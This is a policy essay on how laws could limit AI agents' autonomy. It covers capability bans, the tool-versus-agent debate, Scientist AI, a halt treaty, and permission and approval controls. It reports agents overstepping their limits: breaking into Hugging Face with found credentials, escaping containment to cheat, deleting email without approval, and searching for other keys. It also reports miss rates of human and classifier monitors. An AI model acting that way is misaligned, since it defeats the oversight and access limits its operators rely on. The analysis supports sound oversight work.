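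Reason also criticises the bill for punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The British draft also covers recklessness. If only intentional violations were an offence, a developer could train a dangerous model and escape liability by avoiding any test that might reveal what it had made. The objection is stronger given the vague list of characteristics, because a company can take care to stay below a limit only if it knows roughly where the limit is. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, and the sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty".

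The precursor rule, as Reason describes it, treats assistants and agents alike because it bans models based on their capacities. A model that can hack would be illegal even if it ran only in a chat window, had a supervisor, or had no tools. Someone who had downloaded the weights and never run them would also possess a prohibited system. The fifty-line trading bot would be legal because it has none of the listed capacities.

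This is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that his bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors may expect developers to alter existing models instead of withdrawing them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a new federal agency that would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". But removing such capabilities from a coding model might also make it worse at repairing code. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar said he would give priority to a "skinny bill" aimed at AI that improves AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes. That bill would leave out most of the list, but it would not settle which current models can automate research.

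A separate part of the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The threshold matches the one in ControlAI's licensing proposal and is a hundredth of Aguirre's upper limit. It is based on the model's training, so it too applies whether or not anyone uses the model as an agent.

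Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Some employees of the leading developers have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

### Why ban precursors at all

Both bills go further than banning superintelligence. If a law defines a banned technology by the disaster it might cause, the clearest proof that a system is covered is the disaster itself. A prosecutor could prove beyond doubt that a system was able to overthrow the government only after it had done so, when there might be no court left to enforce the ban. Laws on other dangerous activities usually apply before harm occurs. European data protection law can penalise a company for poor security before anyone steals its data, and American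 export law can penalise a company for shipping restricted software without a licence, whatever the buyer does with it.

Nuclear arms control takes the same approach with more precision. For its inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. The main international guidelines on missile exports are strictest for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. An inspector can use these figures to find a violation without deciding whether anyone intends to start a war. People who want similarly clear limits for AI suggest prohibiting systems with abilities such as copying themselves without help or acquiring resources on a large scale.

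The British and American bills follow this reasoning in banning precursors, but neither list comes with figures like those for plutonium. The British draft would let the Home Secretary set thresholds for the four skills, but a court would treat them as evidence, not as conclusive proof. The characteristics that Reason quotes have no numbers. The pause at 10²⁵ operations uses a number that is easy to measure, but developers could stay under it while the danger grew, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

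A numerical limit on a skill would also be difficult to set because a model's measured skill, unlike the weight of a piece of plutonium, depends on how the tester runs the test. Suppose a law prohibits any system that can get into more than half of a set of practice networks, and a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each. With one attempt per network, it would get into about 2% of them, far below the limit. With 100 independent attempts per network, it would get into about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), far above the limit. To set a useful threshold, the law would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools, the scaffold and the amount of human help. A developer could then tune its model to do badly under exactly those conditions.

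A vague standard is harder to exploit in this way, but it gives careful companies less guidance and leaves more to the enforcer's judgement. Severe penalties make both problems worse. A company that faces only a fine may accept the risk of paying it, but a careful developer that faces life in prison may avoid useful work that comes anywhere near the limit, such as testing its clients' security.

### Bills aimed at agents in use

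Other American bills come closer to regulating autonomy. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a programme to assess systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to evade human control. Duration is not among the British skills, but these criteria also describe what systems can do, and assessing a system doesn't stop anyone from using it. The Senate has not yet debated the bill on the floor.

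Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, are aimed at agents in use. Warner's bill involves a registry and duties to the user, while Gottheimer and Lawler's focuses on identifying, monitoring and shutting down AI systems. A shutdown requirement can apply to a particular deployment without anyone having to judge how intelligent the model is. The billing agent might need a working off-switch, but the same model in the chat window might not, because it would do nothing more once the engineer closed it.

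The case for regulating what agents may do is that actions cause most of the immediate harm, and whoever deploys an agent has a lot of control over which actions it can take. A capability rule treats a hacking model in a sealed test environment the same as one with the password to a hospital's network. A conduct rule can allow the first and forbid the second. It also gives companies a reason to supervise their agents, which the British independence test does not.

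The table below compares how the rules would treat four situations, assuming the models in the first three are good at breaking into computers.

| Situation | British draft | American precursor rule | A rule on what agents may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat assistant guides a novice through a break-in | Has an independent skill, but using it stays legal under this bill | Illegal system | Does not apply, though other laws punish the break-in |
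| An agent repairs billing code under close supervision | Has an independent skill, but using it stays legal | Illegal system | Legal |
| An engineer adds a scaffold to an existing model | Legal unless she is reckless or aims to improve a precursor skill | Illegal, because the model already was | Legal if the agent meets the rule's conditions |
| A simple trading bot runs all day unwatched | Not an AI system, since its programmer fully specified its behaviour | Legal | May need a registration or an off-switch |

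Of the three approaches, only a rule on conduct focuses mainly on the deployment. Such a rule would still have to specify whom it protects. If an agent owed duties only to its user, those duties might prevent it from overcharging the user's account but would do little for another company whose network it broke into. Third parties already have some protection. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found that under the private law of England and Wales, a business can be liable for harm from AI even if it did not intend any. A company that left an agent alone with its customers' accounts could not avoid liability simply by blaming the software. An employer may also be responsible for how its staff use AI, and a professional may be liable for relying on it without reasonable care.

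An agent may act without permission, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and this weakens liability and conduct rules. A shutdown requirement helps only if somebody notices in time, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice. Conduct rules are therefore best suited to systems that stay within their operators' limits. A capability rule is meant for systems that might not, which is why the sponsors of the superintelligence bans would accept losing some useful models. Their bills would be easier to defend if they distinguished between these two kinds of system. The British draft's emergency powers come close to doing this. They would let the Home Secretary restrict a dangerous system's use without banning the model, but the draft does not specify how to decide that a model is safe in a chat window and unsafe when run in a loop.

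## Whether autonomy can be limited while capability stays

The British and American bills mostly restrict what a model can do. A government that wanted to keep capable models and restrict only their unsupervised use would have to separate autonomy from capability. The argument that it could do so has four premises.

1. An AI system can do serious harm only by acting on the world outside it.
2. To act on the world, the system needs access to something there, such as a network, a bank account or a machine.
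3. It has only the access that people grant it.
4. A government can see these grants and attach conditions to them.

If all of this is true, a company could use the most capable model available to repair its billing code, and the government could still require a person to approve every refund. This depends on the government being able to attach conditions to access. If it could only refuse access, it could limit an agent's authority, but the agent could still do everything else unsupervised. Autonomy falls only when someone grants access on condition that a person approves how the agent uses it.

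### Where the premises are weak

People can do harm by carrying out an assistant's plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "affordances" to mean the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none, but a model in a sealed sandbox has some because its operators read its output and may act on it.

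Someone defending the argument can reply that the operators are free to refuse. Refusing can stop a plan that looks harmful, but not harm that arises when many people follow reasonable advice. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives the example of navigation apps. Each driver takes a sensible route, but together they can clog an area and make everyone's journey longer, which no driver could prevent by checking the directions more carefully.

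An assistant's best advice may also be to let it act on its own. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a good plan makes efficient use of all its owner's resources, including the AI. If the billing engineer asks for the fastest way to settle 400 complaints, an honest answer might be to give the assistant the database password. She can refuse, but the advice would be correct because she asked for the fastest way.

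A scaffold takes an afternoon to write, so a law cannot rely on scaffolds being scarce. Autonomy can still be restricted to some extent, because a scaffold without credentials can do very little. The engineer's agent could not issue refunds until her company gave it an account with payment rights. A government would do better to attach its conditions to accounts and payment systems, which somebody has to provide, than to software that anyone can write.

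Some AI systems have already gained access that people did not grant them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used login credentials they had found. Better security might have stopped them, since they relied on software flaws and exposed passwords. But security limits a system's access only while the system is not capable enough to break through it.

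Private use is hard to see because people can run a downloaded model at home without asking anyone's permission, and the developer cannot recall the weights. But most harm to other people is done through a bank, a hosting company or a network that somebody else runs, and these businesses can set their own conditions. They have difficulty telling people from agents, however. For example, a payment company cannot easily tell whether a customer or her agent entered a valid password. Use inside a company is even harder to observe, because an agent working only on its owner's systems may never deal with an outsider.

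The argument therefore holds best for a model that cannot get past the barriers around it, acting through systems that somebody else controls.

### The debate over tool AI

A decade before ChatGPT, researchers were arguing about whether an AI's capability could be separated from its autonomy. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to work out what goals a superintelligent agent could safely have, and Karnofsky objected that it had neglected the option of not building an agent.

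His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He described such a tool as a program that calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given its data, and presents the result. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave out the acting without making the program less intelligent.

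Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He would have the tool report what data it needed and why, and would drop a human review step only once that step had proved reliable in practice. He also anticipated that someone might build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is close to what some proposals now recommend.

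Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, which looks back on the exchange, he argued that tool AI would be far from trivial to build and that it was not obvious that developers should or would build general AI this way.

Karnofsky was right that a system can calculate without acting. A scaffold that displays a command and waits is in what he called tool mode, but it becomes an agent if it runs the command itself. He was too optimistic about transparency. He expected a tool to show its options and scores, so that users would not have to fear being misled, but a language model computes its answers from billions of weights, and nobody can read its reasons from them. He also expected tools to be the normal form of general AI, which was accurate for the first chatbots but has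 been less so since developers began selling agents.

Gwern argues in an essay that agents will outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, speeding up the rest cannot make the whole process more than twice as fast. A person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that regulation could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

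Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can by choosing not to act, so it should never do worse. It can also choose which data to learn from, which parts of a problem to concentrate on and how long to think. These choices make learning more efficient, just as a medical trial can finish sooner if researchers adjust it as results come in.

This is a serious objection to building AI with no agency at all, but a weaker one to limiting what agents may do, because many of the choices Gwern lists take place inside the computer. A model can decide how long to think without having access to a bank account. An agent in a sandbox would keep that advantage, though it could not run experiments or gather new data outside. The comparison also shows only that an unrestricted agent is at least as good as a tool, not how much better it is. A regulator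 would need to know that to judge how much would be lost under a restriction.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether anyone needs a single general agent. He expects general intelligence to take the form of many services, including one that develops new services. For example, a translator might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history and engineering, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler allows for agents that do particular tasks, but he argues that more ambitious ones would add little value and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He concedes that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

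Developers trained single general models that can both translate a letter and repair billing code, rather than following Drexler's plan. His distinction between a job with an end and an open-ended goal is still useful, since "fix the double charge" is a safer instruction than "keep our customers happy". But limiting the task does not necessarily limit the methods an agent uses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a narrow task with a clear end.

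Keeping language models as tools while restricting agents might make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better language models build up planning ability that a future agent could immediately use. It raises the possibility that researchers should speed up agents and slow down tools, so that powerful agents arrive before too much of this ability has built up. That suggestion assumes people will build such agents whatever the law requires. There is no reason to hurry if a restriction would stop them, but otherwise the post gives a reason to worry about assistants as well.

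### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of tool in 2025. They describe agency as a combination of affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that sorts images as accurately as it can is not goal-directed, but it becomes so if its designer counts mistakes about one kind of image double. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, that the aim is to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

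The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. If *D* is the data, *X* the question, *Y* a possible answer and *T* a theory, the ideal result is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose the question is whether releasing the billing repair tonight will give somebody a wrong credit. On one theory, the new code ignores the terms of annual contracts, and the chance of a wrong credit is 90%. On the other, it handles them properly, and the chance is 2%. If the data make the first theory 30% likely and the other 70%, the answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 28%. The system reports that number and has no stake in whether the release goes ahead.

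LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that developers train chatbots to please people, which teaches them to take account of the effects of their answers and can produce flattery and unintended goals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

A system like this could supervise agents as well as answer questions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to release a software patch while a separate predictor estimates the consequences. In the billing case, the scaffold could block any release with an estimated chance of a wrong credit above 1%. The engineer could then leave the agent unattended with less worry. By the definition used here, though, the agent would be as autonomous as before, since no person would be approving its steps. Bengio and colleagues say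 the supervising AI must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

The main result since then is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case in July. Roughly, the argument is that a predictor could do harm through its answers only by distorting many of them in a coordinated way. Such patterns are rare at the start of training, and training does not directly encourage them. The guarantee covers goals that might arise inside the predictor, but it does not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. Be Giant describes the system as still under construction in November 2026, so nobody yet knows whether it could match commercial models at useful work.

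Scientist AI is also vulnerable to scaffolds. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. They propose using the system itself to screen out dangerous questions and answers, but say technical measures are not enough without legislation and treaties.

### What the model contributes and what the scaffold contributes

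Removing a model's goals does less to limit its autonomy if the scaffold can supply goals instead. A model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals of its own, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers usually add goals by training the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. But a scaffold can write a goal into the prompt of an untuned model, which then continues the text as a person with that goal might.

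Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Solving a hard problem often requires continuing to try after an obvious approach fails, so a developer who rewards success may also be rewarding persistence.

In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the Hugging Face incident, attacks dropped under the company's commercial scaffold and instructions. This suggests that the two together greatly influence a model's behavior, but OpenAI changed both at once, so the tests cannot show which had more effect.

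The incident also allows a rough comparison between models in the same environment. Most of the agents ran the model that OpenAI had trained for persistence. This fits the view that training matters too, but that model's share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

The length of task an agent can complete seems to depend mainly on the model. The core of a scaffold is still a short loop, yet the time horizons METR measures have grown rapidly since March 2025. Scaffolds also improved over that period, and METR changed its tasks, so better models may not explain the whole increase. But a rule that limited scaffolds to simple designs would probably not keep agents at their present level for long.

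The model supplies ability and some persistence, while the scaffold supplies the opportunity to act and much of the direction. Regulators can change what the scaffold supplies without changing the model's weights, but a better model will do more with the same scaffold.

### Reliability over long tasks

Aguirre's point that errors multiply matters more for longer jobs. If any mistake would ruin the job, a model that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time.

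Regular checks by a person can close that gap. Suppose the engineer inspects the work after every ten steps. If she finds a mistake, the agent repeats those ten steps and she inspects them again. She never rejects good work, but she misses a fraction *m* of the faulty blocks. If *r* is the chance that the agent gets a block right on any one attempt, the chance that a block she accepts is right is

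r / (r + m(1 − r))

If each step is right 99% of the time, *r* is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. If she catches nine faulty blocks in ten, *m* is 0.1, and an accepted block is right about 99% of the time. The job has ten blocks, so it succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Share of faulty blocks the engineer catches | Success over 100 steps at 99% per step | Success over 100 steps at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
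| None | 37% | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 99% |

With good checks, the weaker model does as well as the stronger one alone. Repeated work raises the agent's average from 100 steps to only about 109, so a rule requiring such checks might barely reduce how much work companies finish. If an engineer approves everything without reading it, the results are those in the top row.

The checks take time. If ten checks take six minutes each and the agent's own work takes an hour, a model ten times as fast would cut the total only from 120 minutes to 66. The checks also help less as models improve. Good checks add 53 percentage points to the weaker model's success rate and nine to the stronger one's. Companies will therefore have less reason to pay for supervision as their models get better, even if the worst mistakes remain just as harmful. A government that wants supervision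 to continue may have to require it.

These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the engineer can recognise them before they do damage. Rejecting a block does not undo an email it has already sent. The engineer may also catch fewer mistakes as the work gets harder to understand, or if the agent hides them. An automatic test that catches nine faulty blocks in ten produces the same figures without a human reviewer, so a developer can use a scaffold to make up for a weak model and increase autonomy at the same time.

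### The dilemma of modification clauses

A rule on agents must either cover or exempt models that are not agents but could easily become part of one. A modification clause like Aguirre's extends the rule to any model that could do long tasks in a loop, which makes the limit on autonomy a limit on capability. Without such a clause, the rule covers only finished products, and anyone can turn a model sold as an assistant into an agent by adding a scaffold.

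Defining "easily" more precisely would not help much, because a cost threshold can separate models only if some cost much more than others to turn into agents. The conversion takes an afternoon's programming, which costs about the same for a weak model as for a strong one. A law covering any model that someone could convert for less than $10,000 would therefore cover nearly every general model, while a limit of $50 would cover almost none.

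American firearms law deals with a similar problem by treating certain parts that convert a rifle into a machine gun as machine guns themselves, so ordinary rifles can stay legal. This works because a conversion part is made for one purpose. But a loop that calls a model and runs the result is ordinary software, and companies use similar code to sort email.

The law could place the duty on whoever assembles the agent rather than on the model's developer. A billing engineer would then break the rule if she gave her agent payment rights without an approval step. Assistants would stay legal, but the rule would stop very little in advance, and enforcing it would require someone to notice the missing step.

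Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one unnoticed agent could do. If the worst result is 400 mistaken refunds, a company can correct the mistake and a court can punish it. But punishment would come too late after a catastrophe, so if one is possible, the case for restricting the model itself is much stronger, even though people would lose useful assistants.

### MIRI's case for halting development

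MIRI thinks the worst result is human extinction, and it would stop the development of more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out how to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that developers cannot look inside a model and set its goals, and that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Governments should therefore halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires much more intrusive measures.

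Inspectors can find the thousands of expensive chips needed to train a frontier model. They can also connect chips with low-bandwidth cables, which are enough for running a model but not for training one, at least with 2025 methods. Telling safe from dangerous use is harder, because both may involve the same chips running the same model.

The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would set these limits on training:

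| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs inspectors' approval and may use only approved techniques |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of ControlAI's threshold for a training licence and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The agreement would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. By their figures, 16 Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many operations in about 17 minutes.

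Existing models could mostly stay in use. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit as of mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using those with openly released weights. They want ordinary services such as existing versions of ChatGPT to continue. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and the owner would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not verify how they were being used.

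The draft has no rule against running existing models as agents. Its definition of frontier development methods excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting. Scaffolds do not change the weights either, so the billing engineer could apparently keep her agent, with its database password and long unattended runs. She could also train the model further on her company's code, for about a week on 16 H100s, without asking permission. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the book's website, restricted a wider range of research, including new development methods that would make AI more efficient to use, but it did not restrict prompting either.

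MIRI's plan would freeze capability and leave most autonomous use alone, which is nearly the reverse of a restriction on agents. The plan makes sense only if existing models are safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. They also warn that monitoring will get harder, or even become impossible, the longer development continues. The models available now can do much longer tasks than those available then, and some have broken into another company's systems. By the paper's reasoning, an agreement signed today might also have to limit how people use existing models.

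Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a halt would deprive the world of useful AI, would give governments powers they could abuse, and might last for decades. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will find that approval steps and restricted accounts offer protection with far less sacrifice. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that researchers are not close to knowing how to give AI safe goals.

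A halt would make limits on autonomous use easier to maintain, because a sandbox that contained today's models would not have to contain stronger ones next year.

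## Limits on permissions, running time and unapproved actions

A government that leaves existing models in use can still limit what each agent may access, how long it runs and how much computing power it uses. It can also require a person to approve certain actions, and require a record that links each action to a person. Most of these controls already exist as settings in commercial products, but customers can turn them off. A law would make some of them compulsory and provide for inspections.

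| Limit | Who could apply it | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools and credentials | The company that runs the agent | Which accounts the agent holds and what each one permits |
| Approval of chosen actions | The scaffold's developer, who writes the prompts, and the company, which decides when they appear | The list of actions that need approval and how long each approval took |
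| Cap on running time or steps | The scaffold's developer or the cloud provider | When each session began and ended, and what started it |
| Cap on inference compute, the computation that goes into running a model | The cloud provider or the chip manufacturer | Reports of operations per second from large clusters |
| Identity and logs | The company and the services its agents use | Whether each action in a sample leads back to a named person |

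### Tools and credentials

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to delete but to take no action until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent began deleting messages anyway, apparently because the large inbox filled the model's working memory and pushed out her instruction. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her rule existed only in the prompt, whereas a login that could read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox even after the instruction was lost. SmarterArticles also reports an October study from Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

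A billing engineer could limit her agent's permissions by giving it a copy of the customer database, an account that can propose refunds but not pay them, and a key that can release code only to a test system. An inspector could check all three without knowing anything about the model, which makes limits on permissions the easiest to verify.

A limit on permissions fails when the agent finds another way to get access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got a login error and then searched the computer's settings for other keys it could use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, points out that agents are designed to look for such alternatives. It recommends that users be able to refuse a whole approach ("do nothing that needs my password") as well as a single action ("do not read my password file").

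Permissions can also be broader than they look, especially if they include a tool that runs any command. An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to give itself new permissions. The scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) deals with this by letting agents edit files freely in the user's project folders but requiring confirmation for changes elsewhere in the user's home directory. An agent can also stay within its permissions but go beyond its task. If the billing agent may edit the invoice code, its permissions don't stop it from rewriting the tax calculation too.

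The main drawback is the work of setting up the limits. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. But a company does most of this work once for each kind of job rather than for every action.

### Approving everything, or only some things

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. If the billing agent takes 1,200 such actions and the engineer spends 20 seconds on each, she needs 6 hours and 40 minutes. At $60 an hour, her approvals cost $400, and she might have fixed the fault herself in that time. If she has to approve only the actions that are irreversible or reach outside the company, and these make up 5% of the total, she has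 60 to read, which takes 20 minutes and costs $20.

Most people may spend less than twenty seconds deciding whether to approve an action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each.

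| What the engineer approves | At 20 seconds each | At 8 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 actions | 6 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| The 60 that are irreversible or reach outside | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |

The shorter list saves time only if something sorts the actions correctly. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting things. In a simulation, the program let through 14% of the tools in a category the user had forbidden. If the engineer's scaffold made mistakes at that rate, about eight of her 60 consequential actions would run without her seeing them. Yan chose many of the test tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the rate in ordinary use might be lower.

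Some harm comes from a series of actions that each look innocent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a file called "report" and later ask to upload the report to a shared folder. Someone who sees only the upload request has no reason to refuse it.

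A list of dangerous actions would also miss much of what worries people who use agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. When asked where they would like agents to pause, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose moments when the instructions were ambiguous. A law could list the code changes that call for a pause, but it would have trouble defining when instructions are ambiguous.

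### Whether people read what they approve

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automatic system proposes without looking for evidence against it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent it. They also found that people monitor a machine less closely when they have other work to do, which is a common reason for using an agent.

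Computer warnings have a similar history. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of the warnings about insecure connections. Firefox users clicked through only about a third of those warnings, so the design of a warning makes a large difference.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid developers who did not know what the study was testing. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 prompts.

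In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they pay attention when they can understand a proposal and have an opinion about it. They may also have rejected more plans because plans are wrong more often than single commands.

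Anthropic sells the automated check that it recommends in place of these approvals, and paid testers have less to lose than engineers working on their own company's systems. Independent evidence shows the same problem in a less extreme form. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, even though players knew to look for them and about 34% of the commands were dangerous. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, which probably explains part of the gap between them and these players, and dangerous commands are even rarer in real work.

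In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers reported their own behavior, which if anything probably makes them look more careful than they are. Even so, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said this. Reading the code does not reveal everything an agent did, because a command can copy a password or delete a file without leaving a trace in it. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so those who delegate the most may pay the least attention to approval prompts.

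Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action unread more often than other developers did.

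In Yan's study, the people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Some of these were probably welcome, since 88% of the group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let it read private messages, and a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Approval prompts often give users too little information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, usually to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

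The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, but Yan's results do not support this. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. Reducing 1,200 approvals to 60 would save the engineer time, but it might not make her read the remaining prompts more carefully.

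A rule on approval should specify what the person sees as well as when she sees it. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, since careful developers may also be more inclined to inspect diffs. Still, an engineer who reads "pay 400 customers a total of $16,000" can see what she would be approving, which she can't from the name of a script.

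### Letting a second model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading does no lasting damage and edits can be undone using the project's saved versions. For other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

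In tests that Anthropic published with the feature, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the August comparison with human testers, it would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. If people and the classifier make mistakes independently, adding a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands raises the total to

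1 − (1 − 0.89) × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 0.905

or about 90.5%. On these figures, a law that required a human click on top of the classifier would add one and a half percentage points and take up most of a working day.

Auto mode still gives the agent more autonomy. The same company also makes the agent and the classifier, so the two may share blind spots. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but notes that it misses 11% of harmful actions. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in web pages and files. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

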